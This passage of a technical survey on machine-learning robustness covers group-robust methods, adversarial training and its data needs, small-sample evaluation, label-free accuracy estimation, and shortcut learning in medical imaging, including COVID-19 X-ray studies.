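| Last-layer retraining | No | Tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Equal-sized groups | Yes | Tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Just Train Twice does much better than ERM without any group labels in the training set, but it still uses group labels to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this field do the same, and their tests on Waterbirds show how much the settings matter. Changing ordinary settings moved ERM's worst-group accuracy between 24.1% and 76.5%, while its average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. Choosing by average accuracy can also favor the wrong method. When Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and equal weighting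 on Waterbirds, group DRO had the lowest average accuracy but the highest worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for tuning should use them for training too.

Newer papers still sort methods by the labels they need. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) places Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining among the methods that need group labels for validation. Its only baselines that need no group labels are ERM, GEORGE and ExMap. GEORGE forms approximate groups by clustering the network's internal features. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) mainly compares methods that use group labels only for validation. Both papers test on Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers already know the bias, so their results are weaker evidence that these methods can find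 a bias nobody suspects.

Waterbirds also makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. Its validation set has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water, which was possible only because its creators made the images themselves. A validation set of the same size with the training set's proportions would have about 1,200 images but only 14 waterbirds on land, so one mistake would change that group's measured accuracy by 7 points.

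## Adversarial training and its need for more data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Adversarial training trains the model on the version of each input that gives the highest loss within a small allowed range of changes. This applies the idea behind group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst of a few groups, to individual inputs.

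Most research limits the change by its ℓ∞ norm, which means that an attacker may alter each number in the input by at most ε. The usual limit for small images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-step scale of each colour channel. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Finding the worst δ exactly is too hard for a neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Starting from a small random change, it repeats three steps, usually ten times per image:

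1. Compute how the loss responds to each number in the image.
2. Move each number by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any total change that exceeds ε.

The model then trains on the altered image with its original label. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack.

### Attacks and natural shifts

A new hospital's scanner alters X-rays in the same way regardless of the model. The change may be large, and the developer may not know its form in advance. An attacker, by contrast, tailors the change to the model and to each image, but has to keep it within a limit the developer has chosen. Adversarial training therefore needs no images from a second hospital, because a program can make the shifted examples from the training images.

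There is little evidence that robustness to attacks carries over to natural shifts, and in Taori and colleagues' video-frame tests, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models. Transfer in the other direction looks no better. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that alter training images to protect against corruptions and spurious correlations, and reports that they do not improve robustness to norm-bounded attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also treats attacks and natural shifts as separate problems with their own training methods. Adversarial training is therefore unlikely to solve the problems caused by a change such as a new scanner.

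### Why robust accuracy can need more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust accuracy in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d coordinates, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ and variance σ² in each coordinate. The coordinates of μ have magnitude about 1, and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4).

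A single labelled example is then enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability. The classifier simply multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights. For a robust error of at most 1%, with ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging n such examples works if

n ≥ C · ε² · √d

No method can do much better. If n is below c · ε² · √d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. C and c are constants that do not depend on the dimension.

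The gap arises because a single example is a very noisy estimate of μ. For ordinary inputs this matters little, since the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input, and most of it cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates. An attacker who knows the weights can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so that nothing cancels. This lowers the classifier's score by

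ε · Σ |w_i| ≈ 0.8 · ε · d · √(1 + σ²/n)

while the score for a correct answer averages about d. The attack therefore does little damage only when n is large compared with ε²σ², and σ² is proportional to √d. More examples help by averaging out the noise in the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55, so the gap is roughly 55-fold if ε and the constants are ignored. But the theorem only covers ε up to 1/4, where the factor ε² reduces 55 to about 3.5. A direct calculation gives a similar answer. If σ is 4.83, a classifier trained on one example has an ordinary error of about 1%. With ε at 1/4, its robust error is about 48%, and averaging five examples brings the robust error below 1%. The theorem is more informative about how the gap grows with image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49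 times as many numbers, so at the same ε it would need roughly 7 times as many examples.

The proof that no algorithm can avoid this need for more data uses only one fixed change per class. Given few examples, the best available estimate of μ is small in every coordinate, so the attacker can subtract it from all the positive inputs and add it to all the negative ones. The information from the training data then no longer separates the two classes. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also holds for a worst-case distribution shift that is not tailored to a particular classifier.

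### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to two Gaussian clouds, not photographs, so it does not give the number of examples a real network needs on real images. A second model in the same paper shows that this number also depends on the kind of data. Every coordinate of an input in this model is either +1 or −1. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, and it is also enough for robust accuracy if each coordinate is first rounded to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer to networks for MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white, greatly reduced the number of examples they needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

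Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the 50,000 training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so the network overfitted mostly in its robustness. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

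However, more data may not close the whole gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the difference in performance between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one.

### Unlabelled images

A robust model must give the same answer for all small changes to an input, and this can be checked without knowing the right answer. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this by splitting robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which does not.

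Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues turned this into a procedure called robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trained a robust model on both using an adversarial training method called TRADES. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. The adversarial step was essential, since ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one.

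To measure the effect of missing labels, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images. Training with these images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

They also proved that in the Gaussian model, robust accuracy needs no more labels than ordinary accuracy, provided there are enough unlabelled inputs. Their bound for unlabelled inputs is 72 times the one for labelled examples, though constants in such proofs are often loose. If only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the proof requires twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

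Relevance was easy to arrange for CIFAR-10. Its images were originally a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger web collection, and Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick similar images from the rest. A hospital could do the same only if it had an archive of unlabelled scans from the same source. (The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.)

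### Generated images

Gowal and colleagues used no outside images. They generated new images with a diffusion model, which works by gradually removing noise. The model had been trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images, then trained a robust model on the real and generated images together. Adding one million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a large network from 57.1% to 63.6%, and adding 100 million raised it to 66.1%. The best earlier model trained with extra real images had reached 65.9%.

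Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a better generator and raised robust accuracy again, to 70.7%. They kept the same network design and almost the same training procedure, and used half as many generated images. Much of the gain probably came from image quality, although they also generated images for a chosen class instead of labelling them afterwards. In a separate test with a smaller network and a million images, they lowered the quality by running the generator for 5 steps instead of 20, and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

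Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then measured how size and quality trade off. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality and fitted

L(N, D) = E′ + A · N^(−α) + B′ · D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E′ and B′ depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. With images from one of the better generators, the floor E′ was 0.56. For a hypothetical generator that matched the real distribution perfectly, it was 0.48. An unlimited supply of slightly imperfect images would therefore still leave a model worse off than unlimited real ones.

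Using these curves to balance model and dataset size, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%. They report 500 million training samples and 300 million unique generated images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, later reached 75.0% with the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated. The improvement came from using a transformer and training for much longer.

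| Source | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real, unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

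The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because Carmon and colleagues tested with a narrower set of attacks. The later figures come from tests that include AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is the standard on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Newer models may have passed 75.0%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) continues the research on generators as a source of robustness. It uses a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal and reports consistent gains.

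Adding more images looks unpromising. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. They estimate that human performance is also about 90%, because some attacks change an image so that it no longer fits its label. They judged that 727 of the 2,629 altered images their best model misclassified no longer fit their labels. But the human estimate comes from only three people, all on the research team, and assumes that they would have correctly classified every image the model got right.

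### Why images from the same 50,000 helped

A generator trained on 50,000 photographs learns about horses and ships only from those photographs. Its images can still sample the same distribution more densely, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training set. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by varying the number of generated images while keeping the amount of training fixed.

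| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point in training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by 9 points as training continued, a clear sign of overfitting. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated this drop. Increasing the number to 50 million raised robust accuracy by less than 2 more points, and Wang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the limited size of the network.

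The extra images have to differ from the originals. Gowal and colleagues measured this by finding each new image's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other new images. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, produced images whose nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time, and earlier work had found that it did not improve robust accuracy. Images from the diffusion model were nearest to a training image 29% of the time and to a test image equally often, so they were no closer to the training set than to unseen photographs.

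Even unrealistic images improved robustness. Gowal and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and drew a million samples. The samples were extremely blurry, but adding them to the training data in the right proportion still raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

With a good generator, real images are still needed to train the generator but are almost unnecessary for training the final model. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with a single attack. It scored 56.9% with real images alone, 73.6% with generated images alone and 73.8% with the best mixture.

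### Fields with a few thousand images

None of these studies tested a generator trained on only a few thousand images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 tiny images for each of its ten classes. The closest evidence comes from TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where adversarial training without generated images gave a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Adding a million images from a generator that Wang and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet alone raised this to 23.4%. Using images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet, instead raised it to 31.3%. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to depend on the extra real photographs used to train the second generator.

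A team with 3,000 X-rays would probably get the smaller kind of gain from a generator trained on those alone. The generator might also produce near-copies of its training images, which would do little to reduce overfitting. X-rays also usually have more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, which in the Gaussian model raises the number of examples needed.

Imperfect labels look like a smaller obstacle. When Gowal and colleagues labelled their generated images with a classifier that was only 74% accurate, the large network still reached 59.8%, up from 57.1% without the generated images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and gained 21.7 points of robust accuracy by adding unlabelled ones, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number with labels. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans and a large unlabelled archive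 is therefore much better off than one with only the labelled scans. The archive would make the model more stable under small changes to that hospital's own scans. How much generated images can help when the scanner or the patients change is a separate question.

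## Testing robustness with few examples

A shortage of shifted data makes testing harder as well as training. A team may train a robust model and still have too few cases from the new hospital or the rare group to tell whether it works there.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose a model gets 36 of 40 cases from a rare group right. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 77% to 96%. These limits come from the Wilson formula:

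( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more cautious and runs from 76% to 97%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends it as one of two intervals for setting conservative confidence thresholds.

Detecting a drop in accuracy takes far more cases. If accuracy falls from p₁ on ordinary data to p₂ on shifted data, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

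n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each sample. For a fall from 90% to 85%, that is roughly 680. With 40 cases in each sample, the chance of detecting it is only about 10%. A fall to 80% takes about 200 cases per sample. Ordinary cases are usually plentiful, which helps somewhat, because with a very large ordinary sample the p₁ term drops out and about 400 shifted cases are enough to detect the fall to 85%.

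Comparing two models takes fewer examples if both are tested on the same ones, because the comparison then depends only on the examples that exactly one model gets right. If one model alone is right on 7% of examples and the other alone on 2%, a test set of about 280 examples is enough to detect the 5-point difference in accuracy.

Small test sets also make benchmark scores imprecise. The CelebA test set has only 180 photographs of blond men. Group DRO, last-layer retraining and Spread Spurious Attribute scored between 88.3% and 89.8% on CelebA's worst group, a difference of fewer than three photographs. The confidence interval around group DRO's 88.9% runs from 83% to 93%, so these scores don't justify preferring any of the three methods.

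### Variation between sites

These calculations treat every case as an independent draw from the same population. Patients at one hospital share its scanners, staff and labelling habits, so a thousand of them say little about the next hospital. If a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of its mean accuracy over J hospitals with n patients each is

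√( τ²/J + p(1 − p)/(J·n) )

Adding patients at each hospital shrinks only the second term. The table shows this for a model with 90% average accuracy and a τ of 5 points.

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Patients in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.9 points |

With three hospitals, the error cannot fall below 2.9 points, however many patients each one supplies. Ten patients from each of 30 hospitals give a better estimate than 10,000 from each of three. Having only three hospitals is an even greater disadvantage when the team has to estimate τ from the same data, as it usually does. The 95% interval then extends about 12 points either side of the mean for three hospitals, compared with about 2 points for 30.

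Even when the mean accuracy is known precisely, accuracy at any one hospital can be lower. If accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about one hospital in six falls below 85%. The calculation also assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the model, which is rarely true of hospitals that volunteer their data.

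### Why the worst of many groups looks too bad

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when the groups are small. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the test has 40 cases from each. Some groups will score below 90% by chance, and the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 80% on average. With 1,000 cases per group, it would be about 88%. An apparent failure on the worst group may therefore be due only to chance, and the same model will look less robust on a benchmark with more or smaller groups.

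A team can avoid this bias by naming the group it is worried about before the test. If it has no group in mind, it can use half the cases to find the worst group and the other half to measure accuracy on that group. This removes the bias but leaves only 20 cases for the measurement, so the result is most useful as a reason to collect more cases from the group that looks worst.

### Choosing a model without using up the test

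Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. If the validation data resemble the training data, this can select a fragile model, because versions with similar accuracy on those data may differ greatly in accuracy when the data shift. Kirichenko and colleagues found such differences on the Waterbirds dataset.

Importance weighting can correct this in some cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a version by Sugiyama and colleagues that weights the validation losses instead of the training losses. With enough data, the weighted validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the target error under covariate shift. The method does not help when the correct labels for the same inputs have changed, and it lowers the effective sample size,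 as it does in training.

Choosing on labelled target data avoids these assumptions, but the chosen model's score on that data is too high. If 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 98% on average on 40 target cases. Real versions share many mistakes, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but the team would still need fresh cases to measure the chosen model's accuracy. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* raises the further objection that labelled target cases often improve results more when used for training.

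Leaving out one domain at a time needs no target cases. With four training hospitals, the team trains each version four times, each time on three hospitals, and tests it on the one left out. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all four. This assumes that the new hospital comes from the same population of hospitals as the others. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that the method takes a lot of computation when there are many domains, and that with only two it sharply reduces the data available for training.

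*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the three ways of choosing a model on the seven datasets in DomainBed. The table gives ERM's average accuracy in unseen domains, with and without Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
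|---|---|---|
| Validation images from all training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Choosing models by validating on left-out domains did worse than ordinary validation, mostly because of Colored MNIST. Choosing them by accuracy on the test domain raised ERM's accuracy by only about 2 points, but it can make a large difference to other methods. On Colored MNIST, it raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. A team with no labelled target data couldn't choose models this way, so the higher figure could make IRM look much better than it would be for them.

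A more elaborate rule has not clearly improved on ordinary validation. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) had each rule choose from the same 64 combinations of settings. His rule kept the 16 with the best ordinary validation scores, then favoured those with high and even accuracy across left-out training domains. He developed it on two datasets and fixed it before testing on two others, which together had 14 target domains. It gained an average of 0.1 points over ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and did worse in nine of the 14 domains. Results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one wildlife camera to a loss of 4.3 in one model of car. The interval allows for a modest benefit or harm, but there is no good evidence that the rule justifies the extra training runs.

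If a team has 40 labelled target cases, tuning on them might gain about 2 points, which is too small to detect with 40 cases because the standard error is nearly 5 points. The team would usually do better to tune on the training domains and save the 40 cases for one final test. If it suspects a spurious correlation, though, it has a good reason to tune on the target cases, because even 40 can distinguish a version of the model with 24% worst-group accuracy from one with 76%.

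A team with data from several outside hospitals can also choose settings on one hospital and test on another. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this with separate validation and test environments. Researchers who do tune on test domains can reduce overfitting by using several of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that settings are harder to fit to many test domains than to one.

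### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital with 40 labelled scans may have thousands of unlabelled ones. Several methods use unlabelled data to estimate a model's accuracy, but all of them require an assumption about the distribution shift.

For example, suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. At the training hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and shadows appear in 90% of those with it and 30% of those without, so the model is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, only 36% of the X-rays show a shadow. If patients with a shadow are as likely to have pneumonia as before, and so are patients without one (covariate shift), the model is 83% accurate there. If pneumonia is rarer but shadows are as common as before both in patients with it and in those without (label shift), only 10% of patients have it and the model is 72% accurate. The unlabelled X-rays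 are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which accuracy is right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine the right labels for the target inputs. If a team knows that only the class frequencies have changed, it can use this to choose a model for each new batch of unlabelled data, as *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) does.

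Garg and colleagues' own method uses a model's confidence to estimate its error rate on the target data. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary validation examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of target examples below the same threshold is then the estimated target error. If a model is wrong on 10% of its validation X-rays, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it. If 22% of the new hospital's X-rays fall below that threshold, the model's estimated accuracy there is 78%. The method assumes that the share of examples below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift, so it fails if the model is confidently wrong on the new data.

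On ImageNetV2 and similar natural shifts from ImageNet, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points after the confidence scores were adjusted. When the target data contained new subtypes of the familiar classes, the average error of the estimates ranged from 7 to 18 points across four datasets. The same problem could occur at a new hospital whose patients have unfamiliar forms of a disease.

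Agreement between models offers another estimate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, noticed that when ordinary and shifted accuracy lie on a line, so does the rate at which pairs of neural networks give the same answer. The two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on ordinary data and on unlabelled target data.
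2. Convert the rates with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Estimate each network's target accuracy as Φ( a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ordinary) + b ).

On the satellite images in WILDS, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 60% ordinary accuracy, it predicts 54.8% accuracy on the shifted images, while the line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 53.1%. Saved versions from a single training run also worked, though slightly less well, so a team does not need a large collection of networks.

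The method assumes that the two lines match, which Baek and colleagues found for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier. Unlabelled data can show when the method may be unreliable, because if the agreement rates do not lie close to a line, the accuracies probably do not either. A refined version had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight shifts with a clear line. On tumour images from a new hospital, where there was no clear line, the average error was 5.5 points, still lower than the 11.9 points for confidence thresholds.

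### A wider test of these methods

*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Yu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Test data | Kind of shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
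|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Rare group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA | Rare group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
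| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Rare group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, the shifts that earlier papers had used most, but poorly on the shifts where labelled cases tend to be scarcest. Ratings that correlate negatively with accuracy are worse than no ratings, because a hospital that picked the highest-rated model would tend to get one of the less accurate ones.

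Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes this failure. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may confidently label a blond man as not blond, and other models with the same bias will agree. To check this, they ran five of the methods on single classes from PACS. These are also subgroups but lack a strong spurious correlation, and the failure did not recur. Small test groups may also have lowered some of the correlations, particularly on CelebA, where the group has only 180 photographs.

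Estimates made without labels and a small labelled sample can therefore complement each other. An estimate that is off by only 1 or 2 points when its assumption holds is much more precise than a test on 40 cases. If the assumption fails, 40 labelled cases will usually reveal an error as large as 18 points.

### Whether one measure of robustness predicts another

A team with no target data could try to predict which model will cope best from another measure, such as accuracy on blurred images or under adversarial attack. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied this approach on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted image datasets. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and compared the networks' scores on several measures with their accuracy under natural shifts.

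Among the measures that need only ordinary data, ordinary accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy under natural shifts. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images also predicted it well, but mainly because networks with high ordinary accuracy tend to do well on both. It added little to the prediction from ordinary accuracy alone, and accuracy under attack added almost nothing. Calibration, which measures whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right, did not predict accuracy under natural shifts when measured on ordinary data.

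Even the best predictor worked only on some pairs. Wenzel and colleagues found four patterns:

- On some pairs, shifted accuracy rose steadily with ordinary accuracy.
- On others, networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy had very different shifted accuracies.
- Sometimes every network did badly on the shifted data.
- Sometimes there was no visible relation at all.

They never saw higher ordinary accuracy go with systematically lower shifted accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a reasonable default for choosing a model, although the later work on mislabelled digits shows that the relation can reverse when many training labels are wrong.

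Accuracy on other real shifted datasets for the same task predicted a model's accuracy under shift better than anything measured on ordinary data, and it still helped with prediction after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. A team preparing to move a model to a new hospital would therefore probably learn more about how it will perform there from labelled cases from a third hospital than from any number of artificially blurred scans from the original one.

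## Medicine: few hospitals, few labels and rare conditions

Labelled cases from another hospital are one of the better guides to how a medical model will perform at a new one, but few teams can get them. Privacy rules limit who may see patients' scans, and usually only a specialist can label them. Many conditions are also rare, and most large collections come from a few well-equipped centres.

### Why medical data are scarce

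A developer cannot gather medical scans the way OpenAI gathered captioned pictures for CLIP. In the European Union, patient records fall under the General Data Protection Regulation, and a model that helps with diagnosis must also meet medical device rules. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) points out that regulators scrutinise the training data and procedure as well as the finished model.

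Public medical datasets can be very small. One collection of breast ultrasound scans has 780 images, of which 210 show malignant tumours, 437 benign ones and 133 normal tissue. *DreamOn* (Lerch, Huber and colleagues, 2024) used 600 for training and kept 90 for testing. About 24 of the test images showed cancer, so missing one more cancer would lower the measured detection rate by about 4 percentage points.

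A large archive may still have few reliable labels, and rare conditions can have both the fewest labels and the least reliable ones. Zech and colleagues trained a text classifier on 405 Mount Sinai reports, but hernias appear in only about 0.5% of the X-rays, or about two of those reports, so the classifier could not be used for them. The team instead counted a hernia whenever a report contained the word, a rule that would also count a report stating that there was no hernia.

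Testing also takes more labeling when a condition is rare. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 positive cases. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, a random sample of about 400 would contain that many, and a radiologist reading 30 an hour could label it in two days. In Indiana, where the rate was 1.0%, the sample would need about 14,000 X-rays, which would take 470 hours to label. Searching the written reports for likely cases would save most of that time, but it would miss cases that the original radiologist overlooked.

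### What changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals use different scanners and settings, treat different patients, and see each disease at different rates. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. In pathology, laboratories stain and digitise tissue differently.

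A single hospital can contain several domains. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it got all 6,254 test images right. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the machine would help a model guess the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

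Disease prevalence affects how useful a model is, even if its accuracy doesn't change. Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai model's threshold separately at each hospital so that it caught 95% of pneumonia cases. It then wrongly flagged 56.8% of X-rays without a pneumonia label at Mount Sinai and 82.5% at the NIH. The share of flagged X-rays that had a pneumonia label was 48.2% at Mount Sinai but only 1.4% at the NIH. Most of that difference comes from the lower prevalence of pneumonia at the NIH, where the share would have been only about 2% even with Mount Sinai's false-alarm rate. A more robust model would not fix this, and the NIH would have to use the model for a different purpose or on a preselected group of patients.

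Poor image quality is another common difference. Lerch and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to their ultrasound images and compared the models with four radiologists. The radiologists did better than every model on the noisiest images, so those images must still have contained information that the models did not use.

### COVID-19 and a nearly perfect shortcut

The pandemic produced an extreme case of a spurious correlation. Many teams needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients quickly, so they took those from one source and X-rays of other people from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to see what models trained on such data learn.

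DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets. The first followed common practice by taking COVID-19 cases from scientific publications and websites. The second was meant to be cleaner, with X-rays from the same region of Spain for patients with and without COVID-19. They trained the same kind of network on each dataset and tested each one on new X-rays from both. The table gives their AUCs.

| | Source of COVID-19 cases | Source of other X-rays | AUC, same sources | AUC, other dataset |
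|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 408 images from publications and websites | 112,120 from the NIH | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Second dataset | 1,596 from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 0.992 | 0.76 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first model lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 47%. Taking both groups from one region therefore did not remove the problem. The two Spanish collections came from different periods, and one covered more hospitals.

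DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in AUC, because a drop alone does not prove that a model used a shortcut. Simpler networks had the same drop. It also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling rules is an unlikely cause.

They then looked for the shortcuts directly by mapping which pixels most influenced the model. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. In one example, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

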